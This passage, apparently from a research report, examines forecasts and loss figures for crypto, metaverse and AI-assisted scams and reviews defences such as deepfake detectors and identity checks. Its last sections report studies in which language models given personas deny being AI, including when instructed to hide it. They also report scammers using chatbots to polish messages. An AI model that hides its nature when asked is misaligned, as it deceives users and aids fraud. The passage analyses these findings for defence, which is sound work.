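Experts have used lists of scam types to forecast cryptocurrency and metaverse crime, and enough time has passed to check the results. In 2019 a panel rated crimes that exploit cryptocurrencies, and in 2022 two panels rated crimes that the metaverse might make possible. Security companies also warned in 2022 about fraud in virtual worlds. The panels did not predict dates or sums of money, so we can judge their forecasts only roughly.

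### The 2019 panel on crypto crime

Trozze and colleagues held a day-and-a-half meeting in June 2019, partway through their literature review. The 27 participants came from companies including HSBC, Nasdaq and Facebook, and from police forces, agencies that analyse suspicious payments, the World Bank and universities. Small groups each designed a crypto crime, and another group then worked out how to stop it.

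The exercise produced a list of five crimes: pump and dumps, investment scams, fake wallets, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and software that hijacks a victim's computer to generate coins. The investment category covered Ponzi schemes, other schemes that promised high returns, and fraudulent sales of new coins. On the second day, participants rated from 1 to 7 how harmful, profitable, feasible and defeatable each crime was, and how sure they were.

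Participants rated pump and dumps and ransomware as the most profitable and feasible of the five, and tended to be most confident about these ratings. They rated pump and dumps as the least harmful, perhaps because several of them thought that everyone in the market knew the risk. They did not consider investment scams particularly profitable or feasible, though they were less certain about the profits.

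Investment fraud has since become the largest source of crypto losses reported to the FBI, so the panel seems to have underrated it. However, the panel had Ponzi schemes and coin sales in mind, while much of this fraud now begins with weeks of private conversation and ends on a fake trading platform. Even a high rating would therefore have been right partly by luck.

The rating for pump and dumps is harder to check because complaint figures will miss many victims who blame their losses on bad timing. The panel also rated how profitable the crime was, and a scheme can pay its organisers well while adding little to total losses. The panel was right about ransomware, which became a major criminal business although academic studies at the time had found it not especially profitable. But ransomware is extortion, so this is weak evidence that experts can forecast scams.

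The procedure may have raised the ratings for pump and dumps. Before the exercise, participants heard a talk on these schemes based on research by two of the paper's authors. They could also watch the poll results come in, so early answers may have influenced later ones. Participants learned about the published research from a review that did not yet include phishing, which the researchers found only when they updated their search in 2020. Trozze and colleagues later commented that phishing received more attention in the literature than its perceived risk seemed to justify, but phishing was not among the five crimes participants rated.

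### The 2022 panels on the metaverse

Gómez-Quintero and colleagues used a larger list and a more careful scoring method. They collected 22 crime scenarios from 39 publications, and their first panel added eight more. That panel met in September 2022 and had 27 members from law enforcement, government, industry, charities and universities, mostly in the UK and mainland Europe. The second panel met two months later at an Interpol event and had 31 members, 28 of them law enforcement officers from 16 countries.

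Both panels rated the 30 scenarios from 1 to 10 for harm, frequency, how easy the crime would be to commit and how easy it would be to defeat. They also rated their confidence in each answer, and the researchers gave confident answers more weight. If one person gives a 9 with a confidence of 8, and another gives a 3 with a confidence of 2, the weighted average is 7.8 instead of 6. The researchers then multiplied average harm by average frequency to get a risk score out of 100.

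The mixed panel gave its highest risk scores to child sexual abuse material (68.8), child grooming (68.5), investment scams (67.8) and hate crime (67.0). These four are less than two points apart, so their order means little. The police panel ranked harassment and hate crime highest, at 64.8 each, and investment scams tenth, at 53.9. The two panels' risk scores were strongly correlated (0.80).

The scenarios closest to financial fraud ranked as follows. Harm and frequency are the mixed panel's averages.

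| Scenario | Harm | Frequency | Rank, mixed panel | Rank, police panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scam | 8.3 | 8.2 | 3 | 10 |
| Money laundering | 7.0 | 6.6 | 11 | 7 |
| False doctor or other service provider | 7.5 | 5.9 | 12 | 17 |
| False broker of virtual goods | 5.4 | 8.1 | 13 | 18 |
| Fake bank teller or other financial official | 6.6 | 6.5 | 14 | 11 |

The false doctor and the false broker both have a risk score of about 44, but the panel expected the doctor to do more harm and the broker to appear more often. The mixed panel also rated the fake bank teller as the second easiest of the 30 crimes to defeat. Perhaps its members assumed that the operator of a virtual world could check the teller's identity, which no single company can do for callers on the phone network.

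The investment scam scenario combined giveaways, technical support scams, fake land sales, rug pulls and pump and dumps. It covered much of Mackenzie's typology, and his paper was one of its sources. The scenario's high score doesn't show which of these scams the experts feared.

### Warnings about avatars and fake staff

The 2022 warnings were more vivid. Microsoft's *The metaverse is coming. Here are the cornerstones for securing it* (2022) describes an avatar that impersonates a coworker, a teller in a virtual bank lobby who asks for a customer's information, and a false chief executive who invites staff to a malicious conference room. The security company Trend Micro expected criminals to pose as brokers who move digital property between virtual worlds and to impersonate official avatars, which would be easy because anyone could collect and copy an avatar's parts. According to TechRepublic's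 *The metaverse faces more than 8 potential cyberthreats*, the company also expected criminals to copy virtual shops, and it thought virtual reality spaces resembling the metaverse would arrive within two to three years.

Academics made similar forecasts. In *Metaverse*, Smaili and de Rancourt-Raymond (2022) reviewed 21 recent articles and called the metaverse a "new fraud marketplace". Trend Micro was more cautious, admitting that it is hard to predict threats to a product that doesn't exist yet and may never exist in the expected form.

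The expert ratings don't independently confirm these warnings. The panels rated how worrying each idea was, but most of the ideas about fraud came from a small set of authors, some of whom worked for companies that sell security products. A longer Trend Micro report was a source for eight of the nine financial scenarios on Gómez-Quintero and colleagues' list, and the only source for two, false brokers and tax evasion. Microsoft's article was a source for the bank teller and false doctor scenarios.

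### What became of the virtual worlds

Many of these forecasts depended on people spending time in virtual worlds. Collard's *Crime in the metaverse is very real* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that 25% of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. That would be about two billion people. Collard says games such as Minecraft and Fortnite have hundreds of millions of users, so the estimate looks far too high even if ordinary video games count. Investors were also optimistic. According to Payment Expert's *Mitigating money laundering risks in the metaverse* (2022), sales of land and other crypto assets in four virtual worlds exceeded $500 million in 2021 and were expected to double.

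Meta, which changed its name from Facebook in 2021 to pursue the metaverse, has since retreated from it. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) puts the total losses of Meta's virtual reality division at about $88 billion since late 2020. The division also works on smart glasses, so not all of those losses came from virtual worlds. Meta cut hundreds of jobs in the division and now does only basic maintenance on Horizon Worlds, its main virtual reality app.

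In March 2026 Meta decided to remove Horizon Worlds from its headsets, then partly reversed the decision within days. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* that most of the platform's worlds are now moving to a phone app for making and playing games. Scammers can still reach people who play games on phones, but a phone game is a very different setting from a virtual bank lobby.

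Gómez-Quintero and colleagues cited three scenarios for the metaverse by the consultancy Deloitte, ranging from a specialist market alongside existing platforms to a complete replacement of today's internet. They said that the amount of crime would depend on which one came true. The result so far is closest to the specialist market, so a lack of metaverse crime would not by itself show that the panels' frequency ratings were wrong.

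### Fraud connected with virtual worlds

Criminals did exploit the virtual worlds that existed, but the best-described case did not depend on avatars. Collard reports a phishing scam in which criminals impersonated Decentraland, a virtual world built on the Ethereum blockchain, tricked users into entering their private wallet keys, and stole their crypto. The same scam would have worked against the customers of any exchange or wallet company.

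Fraudsters also sold false investments in virtual worlds. Collard mentions fraudulent sales of metaverse land and of non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which record ownership of a unique digital item. LexisNexis' *U.S. Investors Cautioned About Crypto Scams in Metaverse* (2022) describes an advisory from North American securities regulators on metaverse investment scams already under way. These scams used the metaverse as bait, just as fake platforms use AI when they promise "AI trading signals", and buyers could lose their money without entering a virtual world.

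The blockchain analysis company Elliptic found transactions linked to scammers and phishing in the tokens of the virtual worlds Decentraland and The Sandbox, but Fintech News reported that the amounts were still small. The tokens also trade on ordinary exchanges, so these links don't show that anyone met a scammer inside either world.

None of these sources documents a loss to an avatar posing as a colleague, a bank teller or a member of a platform's staff. That is weak evidence that it never happens. The FBI has no crime type for virtual worlds, so a theft that began in Roblox, a game platform popular with children, or on Discord, a chat service used by many token projects, would be counted under phishing, identity theft or another category. Children who lose game items may never report it. There is too little evidence to estimate how common such fraud is, let alone to test whether fake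 brokers outnumber fake doctors.

### Method and venue

The forecasts were more accurate about how criminals would deceive people than about where they would do it. Microsoft imagined a fake chief executive in a virtual conference room in the metaverse, but the deepfake executive who cost the British engineering company $25 million appeared on a video call. Both scams exploit an employee's trust in a senior colleague they recognize, but the real one used software that offices already had.

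Predicting the method was fairly easy. Microsoft based its forecast on earlier technologies, noting that fraudsters had impersonated banks and well-known brands as soon as websites became easy to set up. Fraudsters have used impersonation in each new medium, so a forecast that it will continue is likely to be right but not very useful. A typology is more useful if it helps predict which method will grow fastest, and the 2019 panel did this poorly for investment scams.

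It is also hard to predict where fraud will happen because scammers can choose where to look for victims. In the earlier worked example, 20 of every 100,000 people contacted paid the scammer. At that rate, a scammer using a virtual lobby with 1,000 visitors would find an average of one victim in five attempts, and would have to build the lobby first. Phone calls and social media adverts reach far more people. Someone who wants to harass an avatar, however, has to go where the avatars are. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues cite several users who reported abuse and simulated sexual assaults while testing Horizon Worlds, so the panels' concern about those crimes had some basis in real incidents, even though few people were using the headsets.

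The failed forecasts about virtual worlds are a poor reason to dismiss forecasts about AI. The scams in the 2022 warnings needed large numbers of people to adopt a new place to work, shop and socialise, whereas a scammer who uses a language model or a cloned voice can reach victims through the phones and messaging apps they already use.

The forecasts also cover only the crimes on their lists. Romance baiting was not among the 2019 panel's five crimes or the 30 scenarios that both 2022 panels rated. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues excluded crimes that already happen online unless the metaverse would make them much worse or more frequent, which may explain why romance baiting is missing from their list. Even so, their scenarios contained most of its elements. Two involve AI-designed avatars that show empathy, the quality that made people trust the chatbot in Gressel and colleagues' experiment.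 In both, criminals use the avatars to radicalise vulnerable people or push them towards self-harm, not to steal money.

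## What the loss figures show about AI

If AI helps scammers who impersonate support staff or run romance baiting more than it helps other scammers, as the cost formula predicts, losses to those two scams should be growing faster than losses to the rest. The FBI adds up the losses that victims report, and companies such as Chainalysis add up the crypto payments they can trace to scammers. The FBI and Chainalysis both published figures on AI for 2025, and some news reports have used them to argue that AI is driving fraud.

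### What victims told the FBI

People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI, 26% more than in 2024. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $11.4 billion of that, including $7.2 billion from crypto investment fraud. Of just over a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI. Losses in those complaints totaled $893 million, about $632 million of it from investment fraud.

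The table gives the types closest to the scams in the typologies, along with business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| FBI crime type | Reported loss, 2025 | Change from 2024 | Loss in complaints mentioning AI | AI share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | +32% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | +10% | $30 million | 1.0% |
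| Tech/customer support | $2.13 billion | +46% | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence/romance | $929 million | +38% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | +97% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | +37% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing/spoofing | $216 million | +208% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| Advanced fee | $156 million | +53% | $2 million | 1.1% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | +26% | $893 million | 4.3% |

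The AI figures are less precise than they look. The FBI's breakdown by type covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves out about 40% of the complaints that mention AI. The FBI also gives two figures for losses that involve both AI and crypto, $659 million and $742 million. Each is about 83% of the total it seems to belong to, so the percentage is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts. By comparison, crypto features in only 54% of losses overall.

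The average complaint that mentions AI reported a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of the gap comes from the mix of crimes, so it is weak evidence that AI makes scams more lucrative. Investment fraud makes up at least 19% of the AI complaints but only 7% of all complaints, and its victims lose far more on average than victims of most other types. Within individual crime types, the pattern is inconsistent. Investment victims who mentioned AI lost an average of $145,000, compared with $118,500 for all investment victims, but average losses in AI complaints were lower than the overall average for tech support ($33,900 against $44,700) and romance scams ($30,400 against $40,100).

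### Growth before and after chatbots

Reported losses were already growing quickly before ChatGPT made language models widely available at the end of November 2022. They rose by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, then by 21% in 2023, 33% in 2024 and 26% in 2025. In dollars, the 2025 increase of $4.3 billion was the largest, but only slightly larger than the one in 2024. The pandemic and the crypto boom probably inflated the earlier growth rates, so growth might have slowed more without AI, but the totals show no jump that only AI could explain.

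Tech support losses rose by 58% in 2024 and 46% in 2025, and investment losses by 44% and then 32%, so both grew fast, but their growth slowed. Romance and government impersonation losses fit the idea of a sudden change better. Each grew by about 3% in 2024, and in 2025 romance losses rose by 38% while government impersonation losses almost doubled. Text messages about unpaid tolls probably don't explain the rise in government impersonation losses, because they mostly collect card details, and the average loss per government impersonation complaint rose slightly, to $24,600. AI could be part of the explanation, but hardly any of these victims mentioned it, and it is unclear how well a count of mentions measures AI's role.

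### Why the AI count is both too low and too high

The FBI's AI label depends on what victims mention, so it misses those who never suspected AI, like most of the participants in Gressel and colleagues' study. Victims are more likely to learn about a deepfake of a celebrity, because the celebrity can publicly deny making the video. The count therefore probably captures a larger share of celebrity deepfakes than of AI-written messages or synthetic voices of strangers. That would help explain why AI appears in 7.3% of investment losses but only 0.9% of tech support losses, even though the cost formula predicts a large gain for fake support staff.

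The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how much AI is involved. Many probably don't, but the gap isn't evidence of this, since it would be just as large if few investment scammers used AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million a minimum, but the true figure could be lower because the count also includes complaints in which scammers advertised AI without using it.

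In 2025, 4,356 of the 72,984 investment complaints to the FBI mentioned AI, or 6%. That share could overstate scammers' use of AI, because some complaints mention it only as bait, or understate it, because victims may not notice it. If half the mentions were about bait and victims noticed one in ten real uses, scammers would have used AI in about 30% of cases. If victims instead noticed half the real uses, the share would be 6%. If nine in ten mentions were about bait and victims noticed half the real uses, it would be about 1%. Nobody has measured either rate for real victims, so the FBI's figure is compatible with AI being almost absent from investment fraud or common in it.

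The count also cannot yet show a trend, because this was the first time the FBI had reported AI complaints separately, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* (2026). Next year's report will allow a comparison, but the number may rise simply because more people have heard of voice cloning and think to mention it.

### What surveys add

A survey can reach victims who never filed a complaint. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, and 472 said a scammer had taken money from them or someone in their household in 2025. Of those 472, 12% said the scam had included AI or a deepfake, though sampling error alone means the true share could be from about 8% to 16%.

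Gallup's 12% is more than five times the 2.2% of FBI complaints that mention AI. Part of the reason must be that Gallup asked respondents directly about AI, while people filing a complaint had to think to mention it. The survey also covered many small frauds, such as fake online shops, and its 12% is a share of scams, not of money. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. Respondents may also have wrongly blamed AI, like the listeners who mistook human callers for machines.

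Gallup's other answers are consistent with impersonation being important. Scammers most often posed as tech support (19%), followed by bank or credit union employees (15%) and people in government, politics or law enforcement (14%). A fluent voice on the phone would help scammers most in these roles, but the survey doesn't break down AI use by role.

Gallup estimates total losses at $68 billion, several times what victims report to the authorities. It multiplied the adult population of 267 million by the 5.8% who said they had been scammed and by an average loss of $4,371. The average depends on a few people who lost very large sums, so the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. The survey's funders include banks, AT&T and Meta, although Gallup says the findings are its own.

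Other totals differ even more. The US Federal Trade Commission received reports of $10 billion in fraud losses for 2023 but later said the true figure could be as high as $158.3 billion, according to AARP (2026). The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans may be losing $119 billion a year to scams (Newser, 2026). These totals cover fraud in general, so they can't show how much of the money AI helped to take.

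Which losses people report matters more for testing the predictions. Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement. A separate poll, described by ASIS International, found that 15% of victims had told federal law enforcement. In the Gallup survey, federal authorities learned of 20% of scams that took $2,000 or more but only 3% of those that took less than $125. A scammer who used AI to hold conversations cheaply and took $100 each from thousands of people would barely show up in the FBI's figures.

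### Scams that pay AI vendors

Burns Koven of Chainalysis told the US Senate committee that some scammers pay in crypto for face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models, often from Chinese-language sellers on Telegram. Chainalysis can see those payments on the blockchain, so it compared scams linked to them with other scams.

| | Payments to AI vendors | No such payments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
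| Average taken per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median daily revenue | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Chainalysis reads the higher number of transfers as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once, and the higher revenue as a sign that AI makes scams more persuasive. But dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for scams linked to AI vendors and $133 for the others. This calculation is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it suggests that the scams linked to AI vendors received more payments of about the same size. If so, the extra revenue comes mostly from the extra transfers and is not separate evidence that AI makes scams more persuasive.

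Large, professional gangs also buy more of everything, which helps to explain why scams that use phishing kits take in 688 times as much as others. The same testimony gives a multiple of 238 for scams that buy social media accounts in bulk. These multiples mostly reflect who buys the tools. If they measured the effect of the tools themselves, almost any small scammer could get rich with one cheap purchase. The multiple for AI vendors must also partly reflect who the buyers are.

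Selection of this kind can produce the whole difference even if AI has no effect. Suppose there are 1,000 scam operations, none of which gains anything from AI. A hundred are large and earn $6 million each, and the other 900 earn $400,000 each. Half of the large ones pay an AI vendor, and so do 5% of the small ones. The operations that pay a vendor then average about $3.3 million and the others about $710,000, which is very close to what Chainalysis found. These numbers are invented, so the example doesn't rule out an effect from AI.

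Tracing could widen the gap further. A scam that receives 35 transfers a day gives analysts more transactions to trace than one that receives four, so they have a better chance of linking it to a vendor's wallet.

Other errors would make the ratio too low. Many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels, as Chainalysis acknowledges, and compound workers with free ChatGPT accounts pay nothing, so the supposedly AI-free group must include many AI users. Because there are errors in both directions, the ratio of 4.5 can't be used as an estimate of AI's effect, or even as an upper or lower limit.

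Chainalysis could run a better test with its existing data by tracking individual scams before and after their first payment to an AI vendor. It could then compare them with scams that had the same size and growth rate but never made such a payment. If the paying scams started growing faster only after the purchase, that would be much stronger evidence that AI helped them. The purchase might still coincide with new staff or money, but the comparison would at least account for earlier differences in size and growth.

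Chainalysis sells software for tracing crypto payments, and Burns Koven's testimony recommends that governments adopt technology to prevent and investigate scams. That interest is a reason to be careful with the company's interpretation of the figures, where it had more freedom than in the counting. It does not justify rejecting the figures, since Chainalysis also published the multiples that undermine the causal reading.

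### The 1,400% rise in impersonation

Chainalysis' most quoted figure is that impersonation scams grew by more than 1,400% in 2025, or at least fifteenfold. The company's report, as republished by Asia Times, gives no dollar figure for impersonation scams in 2024, but it states that high-yield investment schemes and romance baiting remained the largest categories. If both were larger than impersonation, it made up at most a third of the $14 billion that scams received in 2025, or about $4.7 billion. Dividing by 15 gives at most about $310 million for 2024, less than 3% of that year's $12 billion total.

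Actual losses to impersonation scams in 2024 seem to have been higher than even that upper limit. Americans reported $1.46 billion in tech support scam losses to the FBI that year. If 57% of those losses were in crypto, as in 2025, they came to about $840 million in crypto, well over twice the most that Chainalysis can have counted for all impersonation scams worldwide. The two organisations may define impersonation differently, but the comparison suggests that part of the rise came from Chainalysis identifying more of the impersonators' addresses.

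Chainalysis' totals often change as analysts find more addresses. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of all illicit crypto in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year. Chainalysis also raised its total for scams in 2024 from $9.9 billion to $12 billion. Comparing the first scam figure for 2025 with the revised one for 2024 gives growth of 17%, while comparing the first figures for both years gives 41%. The second comparison is fairer because analysts had about the same time to find addresses for each figure.

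Marrinan (2026) writes in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that Chainalysis misses many criminal addresses but rarely labels an innocent one as criminal. He describes a study in which the company had found 25%, 79% and 95% of the known addresses of three criminal services. When coverage is this uneven, crime can appear to grow because analysts have caught up with a group they had missed. Marrinan also compares Chainalysis' scam total with the FBI's 2024 figure of $16.6 billion, which he treats as crypto losses. That figure covers all internet crime, and the crypto part was about $9.3 billion. Using the smaller figure lowers his estimate of crypto losses, including unreported ones, from up to $110 billion to up to about $62 billion.

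The reported 1,400% growth in crypto impersonation scams appears to refer to money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026) calls it growth in volume, and Chainalysis says that the average payment also rose by more than 600%. If total takings grew about fifteenfold and the average payment about sevenfold, the number of payments would only have roughly doubled. The OECD's *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports a 1,400% surge in cases and attributes the full $14 billion to AI-driven impersonation. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* also attributes the growth to AI in its headline.

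Chainalysis describes two impersonation cases in detail, the toll texts and the Coinbase calls, and neither is known to have depended on AI. The Coinbase scheme reportedly ended in December 2024, so it would not have added to the 2025 takings. A researcher quoted by Chainalysis says gangs that send phishing messages like the toll texts aim to load victims' credit cards onto phones and buy luxury goods for resale. Much of that money would reach a blockchain only when launderers moved it, if at all.

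The overall Chainalysis figures also don't fit well with the idea that AI is helping scammers reach ever more victims. The average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. If the averages cover the same payments as the totals, the number of payments fell from about 15 million to about 5 million. On these figures, scammers took more money through fewer payments, though Chainalysis may have found more of the big scams and fewer of the small ones.

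### A second company's index

TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, has published more recent figures. The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026) reports that TRM rates AI use across crypto crime at 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. TRM rates scammers' use as "mature", ahead of that of hackers, ransomware gangs and drug dealers. This ranking is plausible because scams depend most on talking to people, but the score is on TRM's own scale and doesn't measure money.

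TRM's figures on reports and losses are closer to evidence of harm. The share of crypto scam reports that involve AI has risen as much as thirteenfold since 2022, though greater awareness would also raise it. When the article appeared in August 2026, reported losses from deepfake scams that year were already 263% above the total for all of 2025, or about 3.6 times as high. The Block gives no dollar amounts, so a few very large thefts could account for much of the rise. Even so, this is the strongest sign that AI-assisted fraud accelerated in 2026, after the period the FBI and Chainalysis figures cover.

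### Scoring the predictions

The earlier predictions were about how much more a scammer can do for the same money, which no loss figure measures directly. Below, a prediction is called supported if the scam changed in the expected direction and there is some sign that AI helped, and untested if no figure separates that scam from others.

| Scam or stage | Predicted gain | Relevant figures | Score |
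|---|---|---|---|
| Support impersonation | Large | Tech support losses up 46%, but up 58% the year before; AI in 0.9% of losses | Weakly supported |
| Romance baiting: trust-building | Large, but smaller where labour is forced | Crypto investment complaints up 48% and losses up 25%; ChatGPT in daily use among all 34 insiders | Supported for use, untested for size of gain |
| Romance baiting: extraction and cash-out | Small | None by stage | Untested |
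| Giveaway in a celebrity's name | Moderate | Advanced fee losses up 53%, mostly a mixture of other frauds | Untested |
| Pump and dump | Small | None apart from other investment fraud | Untested |
| Rug pull | Small, somewhat larger for slow ones | None apart from other investment fraud | Untested |

The loss figures contradict none of the six, but four of them have no figures to test them. The support for the first is weak because other changes could have raised the losses. For example, in gold courier scams, which the FBI links to tech support and government impersonation, victims hand cash or precious metals to a person who comes to collect them. About 725 complainants lost $312 million this way in 2025, an average of $430,000 each. Cheaper conversation doesn't provide the courier these scams need.

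Recovery fraud seemed likely to grow as AI made victims with small losses worth pursuing, but this prediction is also hard to check. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery fraud in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. That total may include money lost in the original scams, so it doesn't show how much the fake recovery agents took.

The romance-baiting figures are weak evidence of the expected bottleneck. Crypto investment complaints grew almost twice as fast as losses, so the average loss fell by about 16%, to $117,000. This would happen if software brought more people to the end of the trust-building stage while the number of skilled closers stayed the same. But the average loss for all investment fraud was $115,500 in 2023, $137,100 in 2024 and $118,500 in 2025, so the fall may only have reversed an unusually high 2024.

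The available figures so far contradict the wider prediction that cheaper conversation should lower the average loss by making poorer people worth pursuing. The average loss in tech support complaints rose from $24,600 in 2023 to $40,700 in 2024 and $44,700 in 2025, and the average payment Chainalysis traced more than tripled. Fake support staff seem to be taking more from each victim. The main reason for doubt is that small losses rarely reach federal authorities, so complaint data would miss a growing number of small thefts. A survey that repeated Gallup's questions each year and asked about the size of the loss could detect them.

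## Defences that examine the message or the speaker

Loss figures are not enough to determine how much AI helps scammers, but it is easier to identify which defences AI weakens. These defences rely on signs of a scam, such as a spelling mistake, a stolen photo or a refusal to appear on camera. Once software can easily remove a sign, the defence that relies on it works only against scammers who don't use that software.

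### Spelling, photos and video calls

Clumsy English used to be a useful warning because many scammers write in a second language. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, whose operators had Claude rewrite their poor English to read like a native speaker's. The compound workers whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed did much the same with ChatGPT. Good English is therefore no longer a reason to trust a message, though spelling mistakes in one from a supposed bank are still suspicious.

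A reverse image search looks for other copies of a photo online. It exposes scammers who take pictures from a stranger's social media, because the same photo turns up under another name. A generated face has no earlier copy, so the search finds nothing. Asking for more proof may not help either, since the Cambodian network that OpenAI banned in 2026 also generated images of passports and legal notices. The search takes seconds and a match is strong evidence of fraud, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that the person is real.

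A video call used to be a stronger test, because an operator using a stranger's photos could not show the stranger's face. Face-swapping software now makes that possible, and people are not good at spotting fake video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), viewers watched silent five-second clips of someone speaking, some real and some from seven recent video generators. They correctly identified 52.6% of the AI-made clips and 76.0% of the real ones. If half the strangers someone met on video were fakes of this quality, and the person judged them as accurately as these viewers did, 38% of those accepted as real would be fake.

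Face swaps on a live call are probably easier to spot than fully generated clips. Viewers in the same study caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which include altered faces. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the strangers accepted as real would be fake. A live call also lasts longer than five seconds, which should help the victim. But an unaltered face doesn't show that the caller is honest, because a gang can put a real person on camera.

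### Deepfake detectors

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine automatic detectors. They scored each by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50% is no better than guessing. The detectors scored between 76% and 94% on an older set of celebrity deepfakes, but between 44% and 70% on the new clips. All nine were trained on a collection published in 2019, when most fakes altered a face in a real video, whereas the new generators make the whole scene.

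The researchers broke down the results for two of the detectors by type of generator. Both scored below 50% on clips from commercial generators, so they tended to rate the fakes as more authentic than the real videos. The test was deliberately hard, since the detectors had not been retrained on the new material. A company might do better if it kept updating its product as new generators appeared.

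Detectors also do poorly on fakes that people have shared online. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) summarises a test on deepfakes collected from social media in 2024, in which open-source detectors lost about half their score and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), the accuracy in that test was markedly lower than vendors claim in their marketing. Detectors may be learning the quirks of a particular test collection instead of the signs of forgery, an explanation that *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) takes from earlier work.

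Even 90% accuracy would be too low for screening phone calls. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, 20 of them in cloned voices, and its detector correctly classifies 90% of both cloned and genuine voices. It would catch 18 of the clones but also flag about 10,000 genuine customers, so staff would soon learn to ignore it.

A social media platform is in a better position, because a person can review a suspicious advert before thousands of people see it. Often the reviewer won't need to know whether the video is fake. For example, the 2026 incidents listed in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* include synthetic videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy promoting investments. Central bank governors don't sell investments, so a reviewer could remove such an advert for that reason alone.

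### Identity checks at exchanges

Exchanges and banks ask new customers for an identity document and often compare it with a live picture of their face. This comparison depends on the camera showing the person who is really there. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) reports that criminals now feed in prepared video, replay stolen recordings or forge the document. It cites Entrust, an identity-checking company, which detected 165% more deepfakes than the year before. Entrust may have become better at finding them, and its count leaves out those that got through.

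Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* describes a fraudster who used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. The article relies on a company founder's description of the case, so it is weak evidence, but it shows how one working method can supply many accounts.

With a cryptographic credential, a body such as a licensing office signs a digital record, and the customer's phone proves that it holds that record. A deepfake can copy the customer's face but can't produce the signature. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST, Congress and the Treasury are all promoting this approach. *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* (McConvey, 2026) reports that crypto firms are also adopting reusable credentials and adding identity checks to individual transactions.

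Better identity checks would make it harder for scammers to open accounts in false names, but scammers can use accounts that belong to real people. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) notes that stolen money commonly passes through the accounts of unwitting people recruited through job offers or romance scams. Those people would pass any identity check honestly, as would most romance-baiting victims, who open an exchange account in their own name and then send the coins away themselves.

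### Asking whether the speaker is a machine

People who suspect they are talking to a chatbot can ask it. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona to maintain, then asked each model directly whether it was an AI, using five questions 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it was. In their week-long experiment, one participant asked the same question and accepted an excuse about typing between work projects.

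Newer models vary more in whether they disclose that they are AI. In *RealityTest* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested 17 text models and six speech models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. When users asked directly, the text models said they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question affected the answer more than the choice of model did.

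The researchers then took the best three models of each type and added an instruction to hide that they were AI. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disclosed close to 90% of the time when it had no role to play, fell below 5%. A scammer who writes the instructions can therefore suppress honest answers even in models that usually give them.

Some models stop saying they are AI when assigned a profession, even without any instruction to hide it. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers asked 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, about their knowledge and expertise. The models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when assigned a profession. As financial advisers, a role investment scammers often fake, they did so in 35.4% of answers to the first question.

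Victims may not ask whether they are talking to an AI. The UK researchers collected 3,152 questions from people who imagined themselves in an ambiguous conversation, and only 31% asked directly. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they might offend a real match. The EU and California now require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, but scammers have no reason to obey.

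Gressel and colleagues suggest asking the speaker to do something that people do better than models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks. These tests need replacing as models improve, and they don't detect human scammers. A compound worker who pastes text from ChatGPT would pass them and could truthfully deny being a bot. An admission of being AI is useful evidence, but a denial provides almost no evidence.

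### Filters for messages and conversations

Software can also look for signs of fraud in the text. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer to chatbot developers, using 250 invented dialogues of each kind. They counted a dialogue as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

| Dialogues | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
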